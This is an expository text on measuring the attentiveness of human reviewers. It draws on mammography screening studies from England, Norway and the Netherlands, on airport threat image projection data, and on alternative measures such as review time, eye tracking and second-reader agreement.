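The software recorded the time of each decision, so the researchers could count how many mammograms a reader had examined since last pausing for 20 minutes or more. They analysed only the first reader's decisions, because at most centres the second reader could see what the first had decided. The table gives estimates from their statistical model.

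| Mammograms since the last break | Recall rate | Average reading time | Cancers detected per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds | 7.1 |
| 20th | 4.24% | 64.4 seconds | 7.0 |
| 40th | 3.99% | 64.0 seconds | 7.0 |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds | 6.8 |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds | 6.4 |

Over the course of 200 mammograms, the recall rate fell by 30 percent and reading time by 25 percent. The drop in detected cancers was not statistically significant. The hit rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, did not change significantly either.

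Detection may still have declined somewhat. The best estimate is about 9 percent fewer cancers detected at the 200th mammogram than at the start, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 20 percent fewer to 3 percent more. The estimate depends on what counts as a break. In the supplementary tables by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, detections rise by 3 percent if a 10-minute pause counts as a break, and fall by 2 to 4 percent if only pauses of an hour or more count.

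These results are precise enough to rule out silent lapses as the main explanation. False recalls (recalls minus detected cancers) fell by about 34 percent. If readers had stopped attending to a third of the mammograms and passed them all, they would also have detected about a third fewer cancers, a drop well outside the confidence interval.

A stricter criterion fits much better. The first readers found about 73 percent of the cancers on record. In the equal-variance model, a criterion strict enough to cut false recalls by 34 percent would lower this to about 66 percent, so readers would find 9 percent fewer cancers. If the evidence from cancers varies more than the evidence from healthy breasts, as Sterchi and colleagues found for threats and harmless bags, the loss would be smaller, perhaps 5 percent. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also attribute the pattern to a stricter criterion with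 no change in d'. They suggest that readers quit their search sooner and demand more evidence, as in the multiple-decision model.

### Checks on the English result

Differences between the women, such as suspicious mammograms coming early in the batches, cannot explain this pattern. In half of the trial, the two readers went through the same batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women and read faster as they went on.

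Recall rates also fell during sessions when the researchers repeated the analysis using only sessions above a minimum length, whichever minimum they chose. They ran this check because only long sessions include a 150th or 200th mammogram, and readers who take few breaks might also be quicker and less inclined to recall women.

Readers sometimes set a difficult case aside for later, so the main analysis left out 52,886 mammograms that the first reader had examined out of order. Including them did not change the results.

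Recall rates after breaks also suggest that time on task matters. Readers recalled about 5 percent of women at the start of a working day and about 4.7 percent after any break of at least 20 minutes. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers at one English centre, also found more recalls in the first 10 cases after a break than in the next 10.

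However, readers chose when to stop. Those who felt their concentration slipping could take a break, so the long sessions may be the ones in which readers were coping well. The result might therefore not hold for a fixed two-hour watch like Mackworth's.

The record of later cancers is probably incomplete as well, because it contains only 1.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women. *Association between Screening Mammography Recall Rate and Interval Cancers in the UK* (Burnside, Vulkan and colleagues, 2018) found 3.1 per 1,000 a few years earlier, also with three years of follow-up. Missing cases would make the readers' hit rate look too high throughout a session, but they would hide a decline only if cancers were more likely to be missing for women whose mammograms were read late in the session.

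### A small decline in Norway

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) studied 2.9 million mammogram readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women. In the Norwegian programme, two radiologists each score every breast from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either one sends the case to a joint discussion. The study counted a score of 2 or more as a false alarm if the woman turned out not to have cancer.

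Between the 10th and the 100th case in a batch, detections fell from 4.0 to 3.8 per 1,000 readings, or about 5 percent. False alarms fell from 5.4 to 4.6 percent of readings, or about 15 percent, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report the drop as 19 percent when they summarise the study. The hit rate fell from 88.6 to 86.9 percent, and by the 300th case it was 82.4 percent.

Norwegian radiologists also sped up, from a median of 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 seconds at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for 17 percent of the effect on detections.

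The study left out interval cancers, so a radiologist's miss counted only if the other radiologist had flagged the case. This makes the hit rates too high. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, which covers 487,118 screens in the same programme, found that both radiologists had cleared 735 of the 911 women who later had an interval cancer.

The order of the cases may also have made detection seem to decline. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three places of a batch and 48 per 1,000 when they opened a single case and then paused, compared with an average of 4.2. Backmann and colleagues think radiologists sometimes read a suspicious mammogram first because a coworker had warned them about it. The researchers excluded the first three places from the main analysis, but if obvious cancers also moved into the next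 few places, the later cases would contain fewer cancers, and those would be harder to detect. Detections and the hit rate would then fall through the batch even if the radiologists were just as careful at the end. Unlike the study in England, this one had no reversed order to test this.

### Comparing England and Norway

The two studies' estimates are similar, although their conclusions about whether detection declines seem to differ. In the table, the English false-alarm figures are recalls minus detected cancers.

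| Country | Cases compared | Change in false alarms | Change in cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 2nd and 100th | −24% | −5% (not significant) |
| England | 2nd and 200th | −34% | −9% (not significant) |
| Norway | 10th and 100th | −15% | −5% |
| Norway | 10th and 200th | −28% | −10% |

The Norwegian study could detect a smaller decline because it includes 12,464 correct detections, compared with 7,715 in the English study. A significant result in only one of the studies does not show that the true changes differ. In both countries, false alarms fell about three to five times as much as detections.

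Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest instead that English readers might recall women so freely that they are on a flat part of the ROC curve, where a stricter criterion loses few cancers, while Norwegian radiologists are on a steeper part. They cite the number of cancers each group detected as evidence that the groups differ. The published figures, 42 per thousand women in Norway and 88 in England, are about ten times too high. Backmann and colleagues report 4.2 per thousand readings for Norway, and the English counts work out at 8.2 per thousand women, or 7.4 for the first reader alone.

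This difference in detection is weak evidence about the criterion. English women attend screening every three years and Norwegian women every two, so more cancers can develop between English screens. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that this and differences in the women's risk complicate the comparison. The overall rates of positive decisions do not support their explanation either. Norwegian radiologists flagged 4.8 percent of mammograms and English first readers recalled 4.8 percent of women, so the English readers do not appear to have been more liberal.

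The researchers also point out that English readers spent longer on each mammogram, so they may have had more time to spare when they sped up.

### Recall rates across readers

English readers differed much more in how many women they recalled than in how many cancers they found. In a model by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues that adjusts for screening centre and the women's ages, a reader one standard deviation above average in recall had about 35 percent higher odds of recalling a woman than an average reader. A reader one standard deviation above average in detection had only about 10 percent higher odds of finding a cancer. Even if the readers who recalled the most women also found the most cancers, a large difference in recall would go with a small difference in detection.

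*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection*, a smaller study, compared 41 readers' cancer detection rates at work before and after they took a test with known answers. Detection rates improved more among readers who found more of the test's cancers (r = 0.69) and among those who correctly passed fewer of its healthy cases (r = −0.53), and so raised more false alarms. This suggests a link between false alarms and improvement, but it does not show that readers with more false alarms found more cancers overall.

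An individual radiologist usually finds too few cancers to measure their detection rate reliably. *Recall and Cancer Detection Rates for Screening Mammography* (Grabler et al., 2017) examined 188,959 mammograms at an American academic centre, in which radiologists found 984 cancers. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year would find about ten cancers, but could easily find seven or thirteen by chance.

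### When more recalls add little

Researchers can get larger numbers by comparing whole screening units. Blanks, Given-Wilson and colleagues, in *An analysis of 11.3 million screening tests*, compared 80 English units over seven years. They were most interested in serious cancers, by which they meant invasive cancers and high-grade ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts). For women attending their first screen, they estimated that

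Serious cancers detected per 1,000 women = 6.41 × (1 − 0.52^x)

where x is the recall rate in percent. Raising the recall rate from 2 to 4 percent would add about 1.3 serious cancers per 1,000 women. Raising it from 7 to 10 percent would add about 0.06.

| | Recall rate that finds 95% of the maximum | Recall rate that finds 99% | Extra false recalls per extra serious cancer, from 95% to 99% | From 99% to 99.9% |
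|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | 4.6% | 7.0% | 90 | 585 |
| Later screens | 2.6% | 4.0% | 45 | 317 |

The maximum is the most a unit could detect just by recalling more women, so it excludes cancers that no reader could see. Detection of low- and intermediate-grade DCIS kept rising with the recall rate, but many of these growths might never have caused harm.

The plateau is partly an assumption, because a formula of this kind always levels off, but a simpler comparison supports it. At first screens, units with high recall rates found no more of the highest-grade invasive cancers, or of high-grade DCIS, than units with low rates. In a *Letter to the Editor*, Taylor-Phillips and Kearins objected that the article showed few of the data points behind its curves, and that the curve for all cancers at first screens was extrapolated below a recall rate of 4 percent. They also asked whether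 the extra detections led to fewer interval cancers.

Burnside and colleagues had already studied interval cancers across 5.1 million screens at 84 British units. Units that recalled more women had fewer interval cancers, but the relationship was weak. Each additional percentage point in the recall rate went with about 4 percent fewer interval cancers, or one fewer for every 80 to 84 additional recalls. More recalls therefore brought some benefit, at least within these units' range of recall rates, 1.6 to 8.4 percent.

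The curves also give another estimate of how much English readers' cancer detection might fall during a long session. According to *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, English centres recall about 7.5 percent of women at first screens and 3.0 percent at later ones, after resolving disagreements between readers. If these rates fell by 30 percent, the curves predict that centres would find about 3 percent fewer serious cancers at first screens and 6 percent fewer at later ones. The curves compare units, so they may not apply to changes within a session, but losses of this size would fit both the English and the Norwegian results.

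### Different programmes, different plateaus

In the Netherlands, where the recall rate is unusually low, an increase in recalls was accompanied by substantially more detections. *Delayed breast cancer diagnosis after repeated recall at biennial screening mammography* reports a recall rate of 1.2 percent in 1997–2006 and 2.8 percent in 2007–2016. Detections rose from 5.0 to 6.6 per 1,000 screens, so there were about nine extra false recalls for each extra cancer detected. The programme also switched from film to digital mammography, which may explain some of the increase in detections.

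Based on a laboratory study, the Dutch programme expected to find 4.5 cancers per 1,000 screens at a recall rate of 2 percent. In 2011, it found 6.3 at a rate of 2.1 percent. Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening*, therefore designed a way to measure the trade-off between recalls and detection during ordinary work. After examining each mammogram, 21 radiologists swiped across a tablet to show how strongly they suspected cancer. The researchers collected 42,215 of these swipes, each scored from −100 to +100 by its position. By moving the cutoff along this scale, they could estimate how many women the same radiologists would have recalled, and how many cancers they would have detected, with a stricter or looser criterion.

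According to a summary by OC Academy, Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) reported in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* that the radiologists' overall recall rate of 2.33 percent gave a good balance between detecting cancers and avoiding false recalls. The area under the ROC curve was 0.91, meaning that a woman with cancer would score higher than a woman without it about 91 percent of the time.

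The best range was much higher at the American centre that Grabler and colleagues studied. Health Imaging's *Breast imaging research team calls for raising the acceptable recall rate* reports that recall rates between 12 and 14 percent were best for detection there, that higher rates added little, and that rates below 10 percent risked missing many cancers. The point of diminishing returns therefore depends on the women screened, the equipment, the time between screens and how many readers examine each mammogram.

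False recalls can also fall for reasons largely unrelated to the criterion. In Flanders, the recall rate at later screens fell by an average of 5 percent a year between 2002 and 2016, which would roughly halve it. Yet *Flemish breast cancer screening programme* found no change in the detection rate at those screens, and the programme's overall hit rate, which includes interval cancers, was also stable.

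Extra information can raise false alarms without improving detection. In a Dutch study, *Added value of prereading screening mammograms for breast cancer*, some radiologists saw warnings from the technologists who had taken the mammograms and others did not. Radiologists who saw no warnings recalled 2.1 percent of women, compared with 2.4 percent for those who saw them. False recalls were about 17 percent lower without the warnings, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 women was about the same in both groups.

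Because a recall rate can mean such different things, some American researchers have proposed judging it together with detection. *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured*, an AuntMinnie article, describes criteria that accept a recall rate of 3 to 20 percent from a radiologist who finds at least 6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. For a radiologist who finds between 2.5 and 4 per 1,000, the recall rate must be between 5 and 12 percent. A rate of 4 percent is therefore acceptable for the first radiologist but too low for the second.

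### What false recalls alone would have suggested

At English centres, false recalls fall by about a third over 200 mammograms. There is no good evidence that a break would then improve detection, and it would probably lead to more needless tests. But a supervisor who could see only the false recalls might order one, knowing that false alarms and detections usually fall together in laboratory vigilance tasks. The supervisor might conclude that the readers had stopped concentrating and were missing a third of the cancers they used to find. False recalls would rise again after the break, which would make it look as if the readers had recovered. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that in a programme screening 2 million women a year, the difference between the recall rates at the start and end of a session amounts to 28,400 false recalls.

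A supervisor who saw false recalls as a sign of poor judgement would make the opposite mistake, concluding that readers were getting better at telling cancers from healthy tissue when the readers had probably just become stricter. In the Netherlands before 2007, such a supervisor might have been proud of a recall rate of 1.2 percent and seen no reason to recall more women.

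## Airport screening records: planted threats measure what false alarms cannot

Breast-screening programmes eventually learn about some of the cancers their readers overlooked. Airports have no comparable record of missed threats, because a passenger who accidentally carries a knife through the checkpoint will probably never report it. Many airports therefore plant images of threats among those of real bags and count how many each screener reports. This gives managers a hit rate, which supervisors in most monitoring jobs lack. Airport managers also have a count of rejected bags, but it is a poor substitute for a false-alarm rate.

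### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection uses a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items, stored on the X-ray machine. From time to time, the software picks one at random and projects it into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If it was not, the bag goes to a colleague for the usual check. A message also tells screeners when they have missed a planted item. The system logs each planted image as a hit or a miss, and the screener's score is the share of hits.

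Airports usually plant items in 1 to 4 percent of bags. This also makes targets less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who fall below a set hit rate on these items, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea of planting targets to Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 in connection with radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

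### How many planted images a score needs

Chance affects these scores because one screener may get a large gun in a half-empty bag while another gets a knife edge-on under a laptop. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly these differences average out. They analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years.

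Reliability here means the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. The researchers estimated it with the split-half method, pairing each screener's planted images in date order and randomly splitting each pair between two halves. They then calculated a hit rate for each half and correlated the two rates across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

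The correlation shows how reliable half of the images would be. To find the reliability of a larger number, the researchers used the Spearman–Brown formula:

r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original set of images and r₂ is the reliability of a set k times as large. The predictions closely matched the reliabilities measured directly for different numbers of images.

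| Planted images needed per screener | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight half-years | 125 | 214 | 481 |

The airport planted items in about 2.9 percent of bags, so a screener would have to inspect roughly 4,300 bags to see 125 planted images and 16,600 to see 481.

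A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a screener may be sent for retraining because of a score. The average screener saw 345 planted images in half a year, which would give a reliability of about 0.87 under average conditions.

Individual scores are still fairly imprecise. On 125 images, a screener who would find 85 percent of planted items in the long run will usually score somewhere between 79 and 91 percent. If the airport retrained everyone who scored below 80 percent, this screener would have about a one in twenty chance of being retrained through bad luck.

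### When nearly everyone scores well

The number of images needed doubled over the four years because screeners' scores became more alike. The average hit rate rose from below 90 percent in the first five half-years to at least 90 percent afterward. When most screeners find nearly every planted threat, their hit rates differ little, so it is harder to tell who is better.

Suppose the z-scores of screeners' hit rates have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the average hit rate is 85 percent, the hit rates have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and 100 planted images per screener give a reliability of about 0.7. If the average is 95 percent, the same spread in z-scores gives a standard deviation of less than 3 percentage points, and the reliability falls to about 0.6. Chance variation also shrinks as the average rises, but the real differences between screeners shrink faster.

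By the last half-year, 82 percent of screeners had seen too few planted images for a reliability of 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9. The published counts imply about 200 planted images per screener in that period, down from about 340 in the first half-year, partly because more screeners were working part-time in other areas or on other systems.

Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had just become familiar with the library's images. Screeners were probably not very familiar with individual pictures. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, so a screener who saw 345 images per half-year would see any given picture only once or twice in four years. But the libraries showed each item from four angles, so the screener would see the same gun or bomb five or six times in that time, not counting any training that used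 the same items.

The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent. This restores differences between screeners' scores but makes scores harder to compare over time, because a falling hit rate may only reflect harder images.

### Do high scorers find real weapons?

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting computer-generated pictures. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which auditors try to get real guns, knives or imitation bombs past the checkpoint. They used 1,184 tests in which the item was in a bag, and screeners found it in 79 percent of them.

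Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test, after adjustment for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test. (The article's table gives an odds ratio of 1.46 and its text gives 1.48; the model's coefficient of 0.381 corresponds to 1.46.) If an average screener passes a test 79 percent of the time, a screener one standard deviation above average would pass it about 85 percent of the time, and a screener one standard deviation below average about 72 percent.

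Test difficulty mattered much more. The odds of passing the hardest tests were about an eighth of the odds of passing the easiest. This difference may be exaggerated, because the airport's quality-control team reassessed each test's difficulty after learning the result.

The scores in this analysis were also unusually precise because they drew on an average of more than 1,000 planted images per screener. With only 125 images, the odds ratio would probably be closer to 1.4. The researchers also counted planted images from up to six months after each covert test as well as before it, so they did not strictly test whether a score forecasts later performance.

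Earlier evidence was less clear. Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018), in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, mainly examined whether a 72-image tablet test could predict how well American screeners did at work, and found that it could. They disclosed on a conference poster about the same research that two of them co-own a company that assesses performance in aviation security. According to Buser and colleagues, the 2018 study also compared scores on planted images with results from covert tests, and found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset but none in another.

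These results may not conflict. An odds ratio of 1.46 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.16 between a screener's score and the result of one covert test, because a single pass or fail depends so much on luck. Averaging two or three tests per screener would raise the correlation to somewhat above 0.2. A study would need roughly 300 single tests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16, so a small dataset could easily miss it.

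The same luck makes covert tests a poor way to rank individuals. Screeners in the 2025 study averaged 2.5 usable tests each in four years. For someone who passes 79 percent of tests in the long run, the standard error over 2.5 tests is about 26 percentage points. The American Transportation Security Administration says in *Covert Testing* that its tests are meant to find weaknesses in training, procedures and technology, not to catch individual officers missing something.

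Airports still need covert tests alongside planted images. A screener who learns that an image was planted, or that none was, may wrongly assume that the bag holds no real threat. Covert tests can also assess hand searches and pat-downs, which planted images cannot.

### Images that look wrong

Screeners found a larger share of planted items than of the real ones carried in covert tests. One likely reason is that some planted items are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 professional screeners rated 600 images from one airport and judged 34 percent of them unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or floated at an odd angle among neatly packed belongings. Other images looked fine but showed an absurd scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

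Most of the unrealistic images showed trays of loose belongings. Screeners judged 65 percent of images unrealistic when the threat was in a tray, but only 8 percent when it was in a bag or suitcase. Airports could therefore make more of their images realistic by planting more items in bags, although screeners might pay less attention to trays if planted items never appeared there.

A screener who scores 90 percent on planted images would not necessarily find 90 percent of real weapons. Scores can still rank screeners correctly if the easy images help everyone about equally, and the covert tests suggest that the scores do so to some extent. If some screeners had learned to look for odd angles instead of weapons, the ranking would be less accurate.

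### High scores from rejecting freely

Even with perfectly realistic images, a high score would not show whether a screener is skilled or just quick to reject bags. Two hypothetical screeners who both find 85 percent of planted items would get the same score, even if one wrongly rejects 5 percent of harmless bags (a d' of about 2.7) and the other 20 percent (a d' of about 1.9).

Comparing scores with covert tests does not solve this problem, because a screener who rejects bags freely will do well on both. This may not matter much to an airport that cares only about catching weapons, but one that also wants to keep queues short, or to know who needs training in recognising threats, needs the false-alarm rate as well.

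### What a rejected bag means

The airport in the 2025 study could not supply a false-alarm rate. Its system gave only the total number of bags without a planted item that each screener had rejected. Buser and colleagues explain that many of these rejections were correct, because passengers had packed bottles of more than 100 millilitres, left liquids outside the required separate bag, or failed to take out their electronics.

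A rejected bag may also contain a real weapon. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger note that the system records both such a discovery and a mistake as an alarm without a planted image. They found that the rate of these alarms ranged from 0 to 19 percent of bags across 333 cabin baggage screeners. These percentages were approximate because the system did not record how many bags each screener had correctly passed, so the researchers estimated that number from the average rate at which images were planted.

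The total can be misleading. In an invented example, two screeners each inspect 1,000 bags without a planted item, and 60 of each screener's bags break the rules on liquids or electronics.

| | First screener | Second screener |
|---|---|---|
| Bags rejected for breaking these rules | 54 | 20 |
| Harmless bags rejected by mistake | 10 | 30 |
| All rejected bags | 64 | 50 |
| Apparent false-alarm rate | 6.4% | 5.0% |
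| Real false-alarm rate | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The second screener misses two thirds of the rule violations and makes three times as many mistakes, but seems to have the lower false-alarm rate. Bottles and laptops are targets too, so the total mixes hits with false alarms.

Nobody can interpret the rejection rate, even though screeners check enough bags to measure it reliably. At the rate of planting in the 2025 study, 345 planted images correspond to almost 12,000 bags in half a year. If screeners' rejection rates averaged 5 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability of the rejection rate would exceed 0.99, far higher than that of the hit rate.

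Airports and suppliers still use these figures. Rapiscan Systems, which makes X-ray machines, advertises management reports that label alarms raised when no image was planted as the false-alarm rate. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security-research company, says that screeners in the European Union need remedial training if they fail to meet the criteria for hit rate and rate of such alarms.

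Hofer and Schwaninger suggested recording real threats separately, then adding them to the hits and subtracting them from the alarms. Airports would have to do the same for liquids and electronics. The colleague who opens a rejected bag sees what is inside, so an airport could record the reason for each rejection and link it to the screener who rejected the bag.

### Rejections and hits over a working session

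If the mix of passengers stays about the same, changes in one screener's rejections might still be informative. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes a four-month field study that recorded both rejections and hits on planted images. A group of 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time in a room away from the checkpoint. They completed 1,170 sessions and saw about 250,000 bags, more than 6,000 of them with a planted item.

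As a session went on, screeners rejected fewer bags whether they were busy or not. Their hit rate fell only when they had to inspect many bags per minute. (The sign of one printed coefficient implies the opposite, but this is probably a misprint, because the abstract and discussion both describe a fall under high workload.) A manager who watched only the rejections would have seen a small decline at every workload and could not have identified the busy sessions in which screeners were missing more threats.

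These airport records are weaker evidence than the English breast-screening study that detection can hold steady while reports fall. Averaged over all workloads, the estimated decline was steeper for hits than for rejections, but with so few planted images, it could have been chance (p = 0.09).

Buser also describes an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which the hit rate for planted images fell by 2 percentage points during sessions of up to half an hour, again only when screeners were busy. Meuter and Lacherez could not measure false alarms, so they could not tell whether screeners had become less willing to report a threat or worse at recognising one.

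In a laboratory test, 71 professional screeners inspected bags for an hour, and the experimenters knew which bags held threats. When one bag in eight held a threat, false alarms fell after the first 20 minutes, but the hit rate did not change reliably.

### Planting harmless bags as well

Another version of threat image projection does measure false alarms. The system inserts a complete X-ray image of a bag that experts prepared in advance, instead of projecting an item into a passenger's bag. Only some of the prepared bags contain a threat, so rejecting a harmless one is certainly a false alarm. Experts can also check every image beforehand and remove the unrealistic ones.

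This works only where screeners cannot see the real bags, because a screener beside the conveyor belt would notice that the suitcase in the image was not there. Airports mostly use it for hold baggage, which screeners inspect away from the passengers, and sometimes for cabin baggage when screeners work in a separate room.

Hofer and Schwaninger compared the two versions in 2005. For hold baggage, they combined each of 64 bombs with eight bags of varying difficulty and also showed every bag without the bomb. They correlated screeners' hit rates on even days with their hit rates on odd days.

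| | Cabin baggage, items projected into real bags | Hold baggage, whole prepared images |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| Correlation over one month | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Correlation over the whole study | 0.33 (7 months) | 0.94 (16 months) |

Each half covered only half of the days, so the Spearman–Brown formula gives higher reliabilities for the whole study, about 0.5 and 0.97. The cabin scores were still too unreliable for judging individuals. Almost all of the cabin screeners had very high hit rates, possibly because they had practised with the same library for several weeks. Some of their images were also much harder than others because the threats were placed in random bags and positions, while each prepared bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bag.

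Hofer and Schwaninger did not account for how many images each person saw, which may explain part of the difference. Buser and colleagues later showed that projected items can also give reliable scores if there are enough of them and they are difficult enough.

Measuring false alarms this way adds to screeners' work, because they must inspect images of bags that do not exist. If false-alarm rates averaged 7 percent with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, each screener would need to see about 90 images of harmless prepared bags to measure the rate with a reliability of 0.7. Measuring the hit rate in the first half-year of the 2025 study required about as many images.

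The hold-baggage screeners' false-alarm rates varied widely, which Hofer and Schwaninger attribute to differences in how readily people reject a bag. The records gave a hit rate and a genuine false-alarm rate for each of the 74 screeners over 16 months, enough to test whether those who raised more false alarms also found more bombs. Hofer and Schwaninger published the spread of the false-alarm rates but not their correlation with the hit rates.

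## Other measures of reviewer attentiveness

Organisations that cannot plant threats, as airports do, can still judge reviewers by measures other than the number of false reports. Some measures record behaviour, such as how long a reviewer spends on each item, but the supervisor must then guess how many targets the reviewer misses. Others reveal the misses, but usually cost much more.

### Time per item

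Review software often records how long each item stays open, so viewing time takes little extra work to measure. Slower students were more accurate in Peltier and Becker's letter search (r = 0.79), but mammogram readers in England sped up during long sessions without a significant loss of detection.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the first compares different people and the second follows the same readers through a session. A student who gave up early had often left some of the 24 letters unexamined, whereas a mammogram reader can save time in other ways, such as deliberating less over doubtful cases.

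Practice can also hide the accuracy people lose by working faster. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), people did an attention task 20 times. Spending ten more seconds on a task was associated with accuracy 3.2 percentage points higher, as was having done ten more repetitions. People also took about one second less with each repetition. By these figures, each repetition adds about 0.3 points through practice and loses about the same through speed, so accuracy should stay level while people get faster. A supervisor would see no link between time and accuracy when following one person, but would see a clear one when comparing equally experienced people.

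In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), Hata, Krishna and colleagues found a similar pattern on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Workers who checked questions and answers about pictures sped up from 4.5 seconds per check to less than 3.4. Among those who did the most checks, agreement with the majority verdict stayed at 88 to 89 percent.

Setting a minimum review time is unlikely to help much. Forcing people to respond more slowly was one of the remedies that failed in experiments by Wolfe's group, and a reviewer can always leave an item open while doing something else. Review time is probably most useful for spotting extremes, such as a reviewer who passes a two-page document in three seconds.

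### Missing and late answers

Makeig and Inlow (1993) tracked lapses of attention almost minute by minute. Thirteen men, most of them prospective students on a Navy sonar course, listened with their eyes closed for bursts of noise that came about ten times a minute. The researchers calculated the share of bursts each man missed in a moving window of 33 seconds. This share fluctuated widely within the 28-minute sessions. On average across the sessions, the men missed more bursts when they responded more slowly. One man stopped responding altogether for three or four minutes and missed 30 or 40 bursts.

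This worked because targets were so frequent. With one target an hour, four minutes of silence would look normal. An organisation can require an answer to every item, or ask reviewers to respond to frequent harmless prompts, but a reviewer can satisfy both by pressing a key at regular intervals. Software that shows the next item only after an answer will never record a missing answer, so the supervisor would have to look for long pauses instead.

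### Eye movements and self-reports

An eye tracker records where a reviewer looks. If the target's location is known, the supervisor can tell whether a reviewer who missed it never looked at it or looked but failed to recognise it. The two failures need different remedies, since better search habits will not help a reviewer who cannot recognise the target.

Where someone looks is a poor guide to how well they detect targets, though. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes an experiment by McCarley and colleagues in which people practised searching baggage images. They became much better at identifying threats but no more likely to look at them, and they looked at fewer harmless objects. A supervisor who measured how much of each bag they inspected might have thought they were becoming careless. Some trays are also empty enough for a screener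 to clear safely at a glance. And a bored reviewer can move their eyes over an image while thinking about something else.

Researchers often study mind-wandering by interrupting people at random moments and asking what they were thinking about, or by giving them a questionnaire. In Goodhew and Edwards's experiments, questionnaire scores were only weakly related to how many targets people found.

People do not always know that their attention has lapsed. The man who stopped responding in Makeig and Inlow's experiment did not remember the episode afterwards. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) asked respondents whether they had put enough effort into a survey for the researchers to use their data. It warns that some attentive people may have failed this check because they were too modest to choose "strongly agree". At work, people seem more likely to overstate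 their attention, because a reviewer whose job depends on the answer has a strong reason to claim to have been concentrating.

### Agreement with a second reviewer

If two people review the same items, a supervisor can count how often they agree. When targets are rare, this count is almost useless. The invented reviewer in the first section reported 58 of 1,000 items. A colleague who passed everything without looking would agree with that reviewer on the other 942, or 94 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

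κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two people would reach if each reported the same share of items as before but chose those items at random. Here it is 94.2 percent, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

Confirmed targets are more informative. If the second reviewer works independently, the share of their confirmed finds that the first reviewer also found estimates the first reviewer's hit rate. But people tend to miss the same targets, which makes the estimate too high. Suppose half of the targets are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer finds 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones. Each reviewer's hit rate is 60 percent, but the estimate would be 75 percent. Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that in experiments by Wolfe's group, when one searcher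 missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

How well agreement indicates accuracy depends on the task. Hata and colleagues checked majority verdicts on simple statements about pictures against their own judgements in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, and 98.2 percent matched. The result was less reassuring for a harder task, evaluating summaries of documents. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) selected 12 of 200 online workers for this task. The 12 agreed with one another more than three researchers did, but matched expert judgements less well than hoped.

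Reviewers can also raise their agreement by copying, if they can see each other's verdicts.

### Checking a sample of passed items

The most direct way to find misses is to have someone else check a random sample of the items a reviewer passed. This is hard to game because the reviewer cannot know which items will be sampled, although they could report so many items that few are left to check.

Rechecking passed items requires a large sample because misses are rare. The invented reviewer passed 942 items, 2 of which contained a target. If a colleague rechecked 300 of them, there would be a 46 percent chance that the sample contained neither miss. Finding no misses would also prove little, because even if the reviewer had missed 7 targets, a hit rate of only 53 percent, about one sample in 15 would contain none of them.

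The colleague may overlook targets too. Passed items contain even fewer targets than the original set, so the low-prevalence effect should be at least as strong in the recheck. Mixing in items with known targets would help keep the colleague alert and show how many targets the colleague overlooks.

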